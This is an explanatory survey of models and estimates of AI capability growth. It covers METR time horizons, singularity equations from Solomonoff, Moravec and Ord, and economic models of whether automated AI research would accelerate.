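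Kwa and colleagues had also noticed that, by their definition, an AI system that could do everything human experts can do, at least half the time, would have an infinite 50 percent horizon, because no task would be too long. If such a system ever arrives, the trend must eventually become faster than exponential. This could happen without recursive self-improvement, so faster-than-exponential growth in horizons would be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. Ord adds that a system with an infinite horizon might still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas, and that an infinite horizon would not make it any faster at designing its successor.

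Time-horizon estimates can depend heavily on the human baseline. Using 2025 data, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* extrapolated to the task length at which Claude Opus 4.5's success rate would fall below that of METR's human testers, and got 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. METR's payments had encouraged the testers to give up early, and by METR's own method their 50 percent horizon was about an hour and a half. If better-motivated people had done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the estimate would have been 35.9 minutes.

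### How far the comparison with Moore's law holds

Moore counted physical parts, so the total for a chip made in 1971 doesn't change when engineers design a better one. METR's time horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 when the tasks changed, even though the model stayed the same. The measurement also depends on which people METR times. On five problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the human sample as very small and biased, and the tasks as contrived.

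Like a transistor count, a time horizon does not translate directly into economic value. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. A system that needs half as many human corrections may fail in more complicated ways, so that each correction takes longer.

METR's series covers only a few years, but task length rose from 2 seconds to 12 hours in that time, which is more than 14 doublings. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. METR also started with more data points than Moore, 12 leading models against his five, but its estimate of the recent pace changed within a year, while his first estimate held for a decade. The long trend therefore has respectable support, but the recent trend, which matters most for near-term forecasts, covers only about two years.

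Moore's trend differs most from METR's in how well its causes are understood. Moore could divide his trend into its sources and revise his forecast when he saw that one was running out. No one has divided METR's trend this way. Kwa and colleagues list several likely causes, including a 10,000-fold increase in training compute since GPT-2, more efficient algorithms and, since 2024, training by trial and error on tasks that require many steps.

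If trial-and-error training explains the recent speed-up, it may not last. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once the training takes up a sizeable share. Epoch's index rose steadily through September 2026, with no sign of a slowdown yet.

Kwa and colleagues also thought that AI systems would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and that this would shorten the time to a one-month horizon. Leading models' horizons are now close to or already in the tens of hours, but METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long.

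## Computers that speed up their own improvement

If AI systems did most AI research, their own speed and number would help determine how fast they improved. Good (1966, usually cited as 1965) gave the classic argument that this feedback would lead to runaway improvement, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

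Good's argument doesn't include a growth rate, and its premises also allow progress to level off. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, even infinitely many machines would add only twice the first improvement. A forecast needs to include how much each machine improves on the last and how long it takes to build.

The simplest numerical version is the one behind Yudkowsky's figure of 36 months, in which the researchers run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years instead of 18 months, the total is

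$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Here the machines speed up only at the end of each doubling. If they sped up continuously, their speed would become infinite after 2.9 years. Ord traces this idea to Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data. Solomonoff's own model is more careful because it includes the cost of the machines.

### Solomonoff's research community

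In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) considered what would happen once a machine could solve problems about as well as a human computer scientist. Training the first one would be expensive, but copying its memory into another would cost very little, so each additional machine researcher would cost only as much as its hardware.

Let $C$ be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and let $x$ be computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. Then

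$$\frac{dC}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d(\ln x)}{dt} = aC$$

In the first equation, spending at a rate $R$ adds artificial researchers, and adds more as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halved the cost of computing every four years, so $a$ is $(\ln 2)/4$, or 0.1733. A community twice as large would halve the cost every two years.

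The second equation is the same as $dx/dt = aCx$. Replacing $x$ on the right with $(dC/dt)/R$, from the first equation, and adding up the changes from the start gives

$$x = 1 + \frac{a(C^2-1)}{2R}$$

Putting this back into the first equation leaves one equation for the size of the community:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{a(C^2-1)}{2} + R$$

When $C$ is large, the squared term dominates and growth is hyperbolic, with an exponent of 2. For any positive $R$, the community becomes infinite at

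$$T = \int_1^\infty \frac{dC}{a(C^2-1)/2 + R}$$

| R | Years of spending, at the starting price, to match the human community | Years to infinity | Solomonoff's printed figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.52 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11.00 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 21.38 | 21.51 |

Sandberg repeats the printed figures, which are five to seven weeks too long, but errors this small don't affect the forecast. Cutting spending a hundredfold multiplies the time to infinity by less than five, because most of the growth in computing power comes from the falling price of computing.

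Solomonoff based his own forecast on $R = 0.1$. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then but $100 million in 2025. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, the model would reach infinity in about 2036. On this path, the community doubles after 5.3 years, is ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9.

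Solomonoff thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold, though he did not expect it to become infinite. By his equations, computing per dollar would have risen about 8,700-fold by that point. Those 13 doublings would have taken 11 years, compared with 52 at the old pace. He admitted that past progress had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor, and that confidence in undiscovered ones was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

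His second equation is the weak point because it assumes that a research community of constant size makes computing cheaper at a constant rate. In fact, chip companies had to keep expanding their research just to maintain the pace of Moore's law. Chip designers also need more than faster computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998, and thought it would be badly wrong to expect their progress to fall back to about its 1998 level.

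The model also has no delays. With $R = 100$, the community becomes infinite in just over six months, but nobody could design new chips, build a factory and install the machines in that time.

Solomonoff added that hardware equal to a brain might cost three to ten times as much as he had guessed. But he thought this would be partly offset because a machine with the capacity of many people should be more productive than that many separate people. Its parts can exchange ideas in full detail, while people have to put them into words.

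### How strong the feedback has to be

Moravec left money out and varied the strength of the feedback. His equations of 1999 formalise an idea of the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay gave the "technological singularity" its name. Moravec assumed that each addition to knowledge $W$ multiplies computer speed $V$, so that $V = e^W$. If people work alone at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also contribute in proportion to their speed, then

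$$\frac{dW}{dt} = 1 + V, \qquad V = \frac{1}{e^{-t}-1}$$

and speed becomes infinite at $t = 0$.

When $n$ of the old doubling times remain before the solution reaches infinity, computers contribute $1/(2^n-1)$ times as much to research as people do. Without the feedback, they would contribute $1/2^n$ times as much. The table uses a doubling time of two years.

| Years left | Computers' contribution relative to people's | Same, without feedback |
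|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 0.93 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.0 |

Ten years before the singularity in this model, the curves differ by only 3 percent, so someone looking at the record of computer speeds would have almost no chance of noticing the feedback.

Moravec soon decided that $V = e^W$ was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. But weaker links between knowledge and speed usually still led to a singularity. Making speed proportional to knowledge gave only ordinary exponential growth, but $V = W^2$ was enough to produce a singularity. That equation would hold if the number of computers and the speed of each one both grew in proportion to knowledge.

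Hal Finney, quoted in the mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec*, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. The reply to Finney criticized such exercises for trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, explored the territory between exponential growth and a singularity. An exponent just above 1 only postpones infinity, but a logarithmic factor removes it:

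$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1+\log x), \qquad x = e^{\,e^t-1}$$

After three units of time, this curve has grown about 190-million-fold, while an ordinary exponential that started at the same rate would have grown 20-fold. The curve is still finite at every date.

Kurzweil preferred this middle case, growth proportional to $A \log A$, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives a reason for the logarithm. When the internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable. Kurzweil assumed that the value per user rises with the logarithm of the number of users $n$, which makes the total value proportional to $n \log n$. Ord applies the same reasoning to AI researchers who learn a little from one another. If their number rises from a thousand to a million, the logarithm doubles, so each does twice as much and total research rises 2,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

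This balance would be delicate, because growth could easily fall back to an exponential or below if the researchers also duplicated one another's work. Kurzweil's other route to double-exponential growth assumes that the resources for computing rise at a fixed rate, but Sandberg doesn't see why better technology would leave their growth unchanged. If it increased the resources at all, Kurzweil's equations would have a finite-time singularity too.

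Sandberg's survey covers many such models, and its firmest conclusion is that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. It also lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, a point beyond which nobody can predict, and the midpoint of an S-curve, where growth starts to slow. Only one of them is infinite progress. Sandberg warns that people who expect a singularity are more likely to fit models that have one. This would be easy to do with Moravec's equations, because a small change in the formula determines whether they produce a singularity.

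### Improvement in rounds

All these equations leave out the kind of delay that Roodman discussed for world output. A better chip or AI system can't help with the next improvement until someone has built it and put it to work. Ord's main result is about the length of this delay, called the generation time.

Suppose a computer improves itself in rounds that each take a year. Only ten rounds fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end, however strong the feedback. If capability grew continuously at a rate equal to its square, it would follow a hyperbola and become infinite in a finite time. If each yearly round instead adds the square of current capability, growth is double exponential. Capability also stays finite over the ten years if rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum length, even one second.

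Reaching infinity in finite time therefore requires infinitely many rounds whose lengths have a finite sum. It may not be enough for the rounds to shrink towards zero. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, the total eventually passes any bound, although the first million rounds take only 14.4 years. If they last 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into about 20 months. Ord calls the requirement of a finite sum the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradox about crossing infinitely many ever-shorter distances.

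Capability must also pass every bound if the rounds go on forever, but this is a much weaker requirement. Adding 1 each time is enough, and so is adding only $1/n$ in round $n$. Ord's theorem is that a singularity occurs exactly when both conditions hold:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad A_n \text{ grows without bound}$$

Very large gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, round $n$ takes time $1/n$ and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$, but there is no singularity. In another, round $n$ takes time $1/n^{1.01}$ and adds only $1/n$ to $A$, and there is a singularity.

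Suppose that time is in years and $A$ starts at 1. In the first example, $A$ goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. In the second, $A$ has gained only about 91 after 60 years, and it reaches infinity after about 100. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will be over any period that people care about.

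Doubling times can't be used to determine whether there will be a singularity, because they combine the size of each gain with the time it takes. Suppose every round takes six months, and the rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from six months to three months, six weeks and then three weeks. It keeps approaching zero, but there can be no singularity because every round takes the same amount of time.

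Sandberg's survey includes two older models in which events come faster and faster. Gerald Hawkins dated a series of "mindsteps", or basic shifts in human thought, with each gap a quarter as long as the one before. The gaps add up to a finite length of time, so the series ends around 2053, but Hawkins based it on five data points. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues modelled cities that outgrow their resources and collapse unless an innovation raises the limit, and each innovation has to come more quickly than the last. If there were a limit to how fast people could innovate, such a city would collapse before it reached the singularity.

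### Minimum times and the phases of an explosion

The series that begins with doublings of 2, 1 and ½ years satisfies Ord's theorem, but manufacturing could not keep up with it. The tenth doubling would have to take 34 hours and the twentieth two minutes. Even a perfect designer would need a factory to make the chips and workers or robots to install them.

Software rounds can be much shorter than hardware rounds. According to Ord, a round takes decades if it involves a successor to the machines that print today's finest chips, months if it involves a better way to train a model from scratch, and seconds if an AI system only rewrites the program that manages its prompts and tools. But the shortest rounds change only a small part of the system, and their gains would probably run out if everything else stayed the same. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered systems that make their successors'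 training faster each time, but they also did not suggest that this could go on indefinitely.

It seems very likely that each round of improvement has a minimum time, but nobody knows how short it is. Ord gives only rough estimates of how long rounds take, and suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their own figures. Developers can save time by training smaller models or running experiments in parallel, but a large model may behave differently from a small one, and running experiments in parallel doesn't shorten the longest one. A very capable AI system might predict results well enough to skip many experiments, which could make a round much shorter, though not instantaneous.

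The result also holds when improvement doesn't arrive in separate generations. A laboratory may have hundreds of overlapping projects, so that progress looks smooth. Ord finds that a fixed delay prevents a singularity even in a continuous equation, so the size of the steps doesn't matter.

If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, it slows to a plateau.

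For example, suppose each round of improvement raises capability by 30 percent. The first round takes six months, and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, capability would become infinite after five years.

| Time | Round length | Capability | Current growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 months | 1 | 1.7-fold |
| 4¼ years | 1 month | 112 | 23-fold |
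| 5 years | 1 month | about 1,200 | 23-fold |

With the minimum, capability reaches 1,200 instead of infinity, but it is still growing 23-fold a year. Growth in the middle phase would also look hyperbolic, so a hyperbola could fit the data well for four years and then stop fitting.

The plateau might come much earlier than people expect when they imagine a perfect reasoner. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data each have limits, and an AI system could stall because of a flaw in its original design. If the system came close to one of these limits before rounds of improvement reached their minimum length, the machine-speed phase might never happen. The phases also depend on each round giving a constant percentage gain. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth would be linear once rounds reached their minimum length.

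A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, argues from the steady rise of chess programs' ratings that gains may be of this smaller, constant kind. By Ord's theorem, constant gains can still lead to a singularity if rounds shorten fast enough. But if every hundred rating points takes twice as much computing as the last hundred, the supply of computing has to double in less and less time for the rounds to keep shortening, and factories soon can't keep up.

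### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord's result removes the singularity, the point where the growth curve becomes vertical, but sets no useful limit on how steep the curve can get. If growth is 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on, capability rises 310-fold in a year, yet this path never reaches a singularity.

Measurements made during an explosion couldn't show whether a singularity was coming, because both of Ord's conditions concern what happens over infinitely many rounds. Growing returns from improvements would be some evidence of an explosion, but the returns could fall later. The length of each round, and how much further developers could shorten it, would be at least as informative.

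AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the growth curve. If AI made all of this research ten times faster, an exponential curve would stay exponential, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Ord thinks this alone would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, since safety research, company decisions and governments might not speed up nearly as much.

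## Research models in which ideas get harder to find

Most recent models of self-improving AI start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. The equation allows for the possibility that each discovery makes the next one harder. These models drop Solomonoff's assumption that a constant number of researchers makes steady progress. In them, AI research may speed up or slow down, depending on two numbers that several groups have tried to estimate.

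### Jones's equation

By the 1990s, rich countries employed several times as many researchers as they had in 1950, but their economies were growing no faster. Jones explained this with

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^m A^{1-b}$$

where $A$ is technology, $L$ the number of researchers and $\delta$ the productivity of each. The power $m$ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work or struggle to coordinate. If $m$ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 percent. The power $b$ is above zero when ideas get harder to find.

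Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$g_A = \frac{\delta L^m}{A^b}$$

With a fixed number of researchers, the top of this fraction stays the same while the bottom rises, so growth slows with every advance. If $b$ is 0.4, each doubling of technology takes 32 percent longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes 12 years.

A society can hold growth steady only by adding researchers. The fraction stays constant when $L^m$ rises as fast as $A^b$, which means that

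$$g_A = \frac{m}{b}\,g_L$$

where $g_L$ is the growth rate of the research workforce. For example, if $m/b$ is one-half and the workforce grows 4 percent a year, technology grows 2 percent a year. Economists call this growth "semi-endogenous". Research within the model produces it, but in the long run its pace depends on population growth, which usually comes from outside the model. As Ord notes, Jones also suggested that better technology had made the larger population possible.

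Growth theorists have another explanation for why more researchers did not bring faster growth. In "second-wave" endogenous models, researchers spread across more kinds of product as the economy grows, so each product gets no more research effort than before. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes this approach and Jones's as the two main ones in current theory. Members of the effective altruism community who forecast the effects of AI have almost always used Jones's.

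### AI systems as the researchers

AI systems that can do research could change the result because improving their software also adds researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this feedback loop, in which the larger effective research workforce produces still better systems.

Suppose AI systems can do everything a human researcher does. Let $C$ be the computing power available to run them and $A$ the efficiency of their software, meaning how much research work they do per unit of computing. The workforce is then $L = CA$. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

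$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^m A^{1+m-b}$$

The growth exponent is $r = 1 + m - b$, so with fixed computing power, growth accelerates when $m$ is greater than $b$. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^m$, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by $2^b$.

The table shows one case on each side of the threshold and, for comparison, a case with a fixed number of human researchers. In every case the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

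| Researchers | m | b | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, fixed computing power | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| People, fixed number | 0.6 | 0.4 | 16 months | 12 years | 47 years |
| AI, fixed computing power | 0.4 | 0.6 | 14 months | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| People, fixed number | 0.4 | 0.6 | 18 months | 42 years | 122 years |

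In the first case, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and efficiency reaches infinity after 7.7 years. In the third case, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, so growth slows. Even then, AI researchers achieve a thousandfold gain six times as fast as human researchers would.

In their 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use the letter $r$ for the ratio $m/b$, which is different from the growth exponent. In the first case above, the ratio is 1.5 and the growth exponent is 1.2. Both equal 1 at the threshold, so either is enough to tell whether growth accelerates. But the ratio alone doesn't determine how quickly it accelerates. With $m = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, the ratio is still 1.5, but the exponent is only 1.1 and efficiency takes 15 years to reach infinity.

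### Estimates for software

The formula for steady growth implies that $m/b$, the returns ratio, can be measured by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. A ratio of 1 means that efficiency doubles each time effort doubles.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the ratio for computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Eth and Davidson compared doubling times in several areas of software with the growth of research inputs, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the ratio for computer vision. Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for vision and for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) collects these results and adds a new estimate.

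| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | none listed | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

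Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1. The chess result has the only central value below 1, and chess programs may be a poor guide to the software that trains and runs language models.

The data are also weak. AI companies publish little about how much computing they use to train their models, so outsiders must estimate efficiency gains. Researchers often measure effort by the number of employees, many of whom do no research. An estimate that counts only staff also credits them with progress that came from having more computers for experiments. The formula assumes steady growth over the period measured, but Tadepalli had to combine efficiency data from 2024 and 2025 with staff growth since late 2022.

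Even a perfect estimate from past data might not apply to a much larger workforce. The equation treats $m$ as a constant, so doubling a workforce of one million researchers helps as much, in percentage terms, as doubling a workforce of one hundred. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a researcher who modelled the problem calls this extrapolation implausible, because people can divide research into only so many useful tasks at once, but still thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion. In the first case in the table, acceleration would stop once $m$ fell from 0.6 to 0.4.

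### Feedback between software, chips and the economy

Even if software can't sustain an acceleration alone, it might do so together with other technologies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's model to a network of research sectors. In this model, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and economic growth funds more research in all of them.

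A simple example shows why these links matter. Suppose software and chip design each have a growth exponent of 0.8, so progress in either would slow down without help from the other. Now let every 1 percent improvement in one also speed up progress in the other by 0.3 percent:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{0.8}B^{0.3}, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = kB^{0.8}A^{0.3}$$

Here $A$ is software efficiency and $B$ is chip performance. If they start equal, they stay equal, and both equations become $dA/dt = kA^{1.1}$. Each technology then accelerates, although neither could have done so alone. The general test by Davidson and colleagues uses a table of all such effects between sectors. Growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these effects outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

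In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks did not prevent a singularity as long as AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Ord's work on generation time gives a reason to treat the six-year figure cautiously, since new chips take months or years to design and manufacture.

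Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain an acceleration on its own: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The chip production loop is probably the slowest, because it requires new factories. A software loop could run on existing computers, so its odds matter more for whether AI could improve dramatically within a year or two.

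The economic loop can operate within a single company, before AI has any visible effect on national output. A better model brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. For now, though, investors finance much of what AI companies spend because they expect future returns. The loop could therefore continue for a while even if revenue disappointed, but it could also stop if investors lost confidence.

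### A threshold of 15 percent per point

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026), by nine economists and AI researchers, tried to measure how close the loop was to sustaining itself. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the number of people and the amount of computing power stop growing. Its model separates the efficiency of training methods from the capability of the resulting AI. Efficiency means how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. In the simpler model, $A$ stood for the amount of work done by AI systems already running.

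They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their condition multiplies the links in the loop:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times e \times 6.5 > 1$$

The first term is the returns ratio, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of all research effort, including computing for experiments. The second term, $e$, is the proportional increase in research effort when the index rises by one point. The value 6.5 comes from past data on how scores rise with training compute. Doubling efficiency would therefore add about 4.5 points, assuming that better methods raise capability as much as an equal increase in computing.

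Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has too, which makes the first term 1. The loop then sustains itself if $e$ is above $1/6.5$, or about 15 percent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to raise the company's research effort by more than about 15 percent.

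Nobody has measured $e$ directly. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from the 16 points separating Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that was the whole gain over 16 points, then

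$$e \approx \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 9\%$$

This value is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would put $e$ at 2 to 4 percent. For $e$ to reach 15 percent per point, the gain would have had to be elevenfold.

The conclusion that the loop is not yet strong enough depends on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table shows how the threshold changes if research effort triples each year.

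| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns ratio | Required gain in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The 10-fold figure is a 2026 estimate by Ho that covers every stage of AI development, while the two lowest figures come from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues of the first stage of training. With the 10-fold figure and a fourfold gain in productivity, the loop would already be strong enough. With the METR survey's figures, it would be too weak in every row.

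Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is getting stronger, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the fourfold gain is real but productivity doubled over the first 11 points and again over the last five, the recent value of $e$ would be about 14 percent, just below the threshold. Their finding is therefore consistent with a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, as they point out.

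### Experiments need computing power

So far the model includes only the thinking and programming that go into AI research. But developers usually have to test an idea by training an AI model, and adding AI researchers doesn't add chips for those tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments.

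Suppose that researchers' labour accounts for a third of research effort, so that 1 percent more labour raises effort by a third of a percent, and experiments account for the rest. That share is plausible, since one study put salaries at about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If the computing power for experiments is fixed, the growth exponent falls from $1 + m - b$ to $1 + m/3 - b$, and acceleration requires a returns ratio above 3. The central values of the estimates listed earlier are all below that. If experiments and labour could not replace each other at all, extra AI researchers would soon contribute nothing.

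One reply is that better software also reduces the computing needed for experiments. If developers need half as much computing to train a model of a given ability, they can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. When better software reduces the computing needed for experiments as much as it does for AI labour, the original condition, $m > b$, applies again.

The reply works only if the results of small experiments carry over to large models. Nobody knows whether developers must run larger experiments as their best models grow. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how companies responded to changes in relative prices, to try to measure how easily labour can replace experimental computing. Their estimates ranged from almost no substitution to a great deal, so the study did not settle the question.

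There is stronger evidence that past improvements depended on larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the scale of leading models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits grow with scale explained a factor of about 2,700, and the remaining 2.6-fold gain would have been the same at any scale. Without larger training runs, developers would have gained far less from these innovations.

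Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected more computing power. With fixed computing power, they might look for different improvements. That is possible, but the record comes from a period when computing power grew rapidly, so it provides little evidence of how well researchers could do without that growth.

A METR experiment provides some early evidence about AI labour. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that outside contributors have long been optimising. METR interviewed contributors and estimated that each 1 percent of extra speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found some improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. More labour from agents like these would not sustain a feedback loop in AI research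 for long. But METR based the agents' cost curve on a single run, and a more capable system might find improvements that these agents missed.

Data could also limit progress. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress attributed to better algorithms came from better training data. AI systems could produce some of that data, for example by designing new training exercises, but developers can remove poor-quality text from an existing collection only once.

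### Efficiency and capability

The simple model treats labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency, so it assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A model of this kind implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. But a million copies of a mediocre AI system may not produce the ideas of one excellent researcher.

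Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, while efficiency is how much AI accomplishes on those tasks with a given amount of computing. A software-driven explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people slow research down, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to handle more tasks. Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from Charles Jones, similarly argues that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

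To estimate capability growth, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. In the main estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still requires humans, so three doublings would reduce 100 hours of human work to about six. Tadepalli counted only the 46 percent of horizon growth that an earlier study attributed to software, because the model holds computing power fixed.

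Each condition has its own returns ratio, and both ratios must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the ratio at 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor and the model leaves out experimental computing. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 percent of the simulations, and uncertainty about its growth rate mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

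The capability estimate is probably too favourable. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software problems, and the calculation assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. But choosing a promising research direction may take an expert only a few minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. If AI could not learn to make such choices, its share of research would level off well below 100 percent, however long its time horizon became.

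Ord argues that the efficiency model might be too pessimistic, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best combination of efficiency and intelligence improvements. He therefore regards the model as something of a lower bound. This is reasonable once AI can do all the work of human researchers, as the model assumes. Until then, Tadepalli's results suggest that the model is too optimistic, because an efficiency estimate ignores the tasks that AI can't yet do.

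An acceleration could also remain narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without improving as much at other useful work. Benchmark scores for software and mathematics might then rise rapidly while the economy changed little. Even within AI development, progress might come in spurts. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the computing power. If AI improved one part until it needed almost no computing power, overall efficiency would only about double, and further progress would depend on the other part.

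### Thorstad's criticism

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion assume far too much about growth. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but objects to the claim that self-improving machines will then keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Thorstad argues that such extraordinary claims need equally strong evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations.

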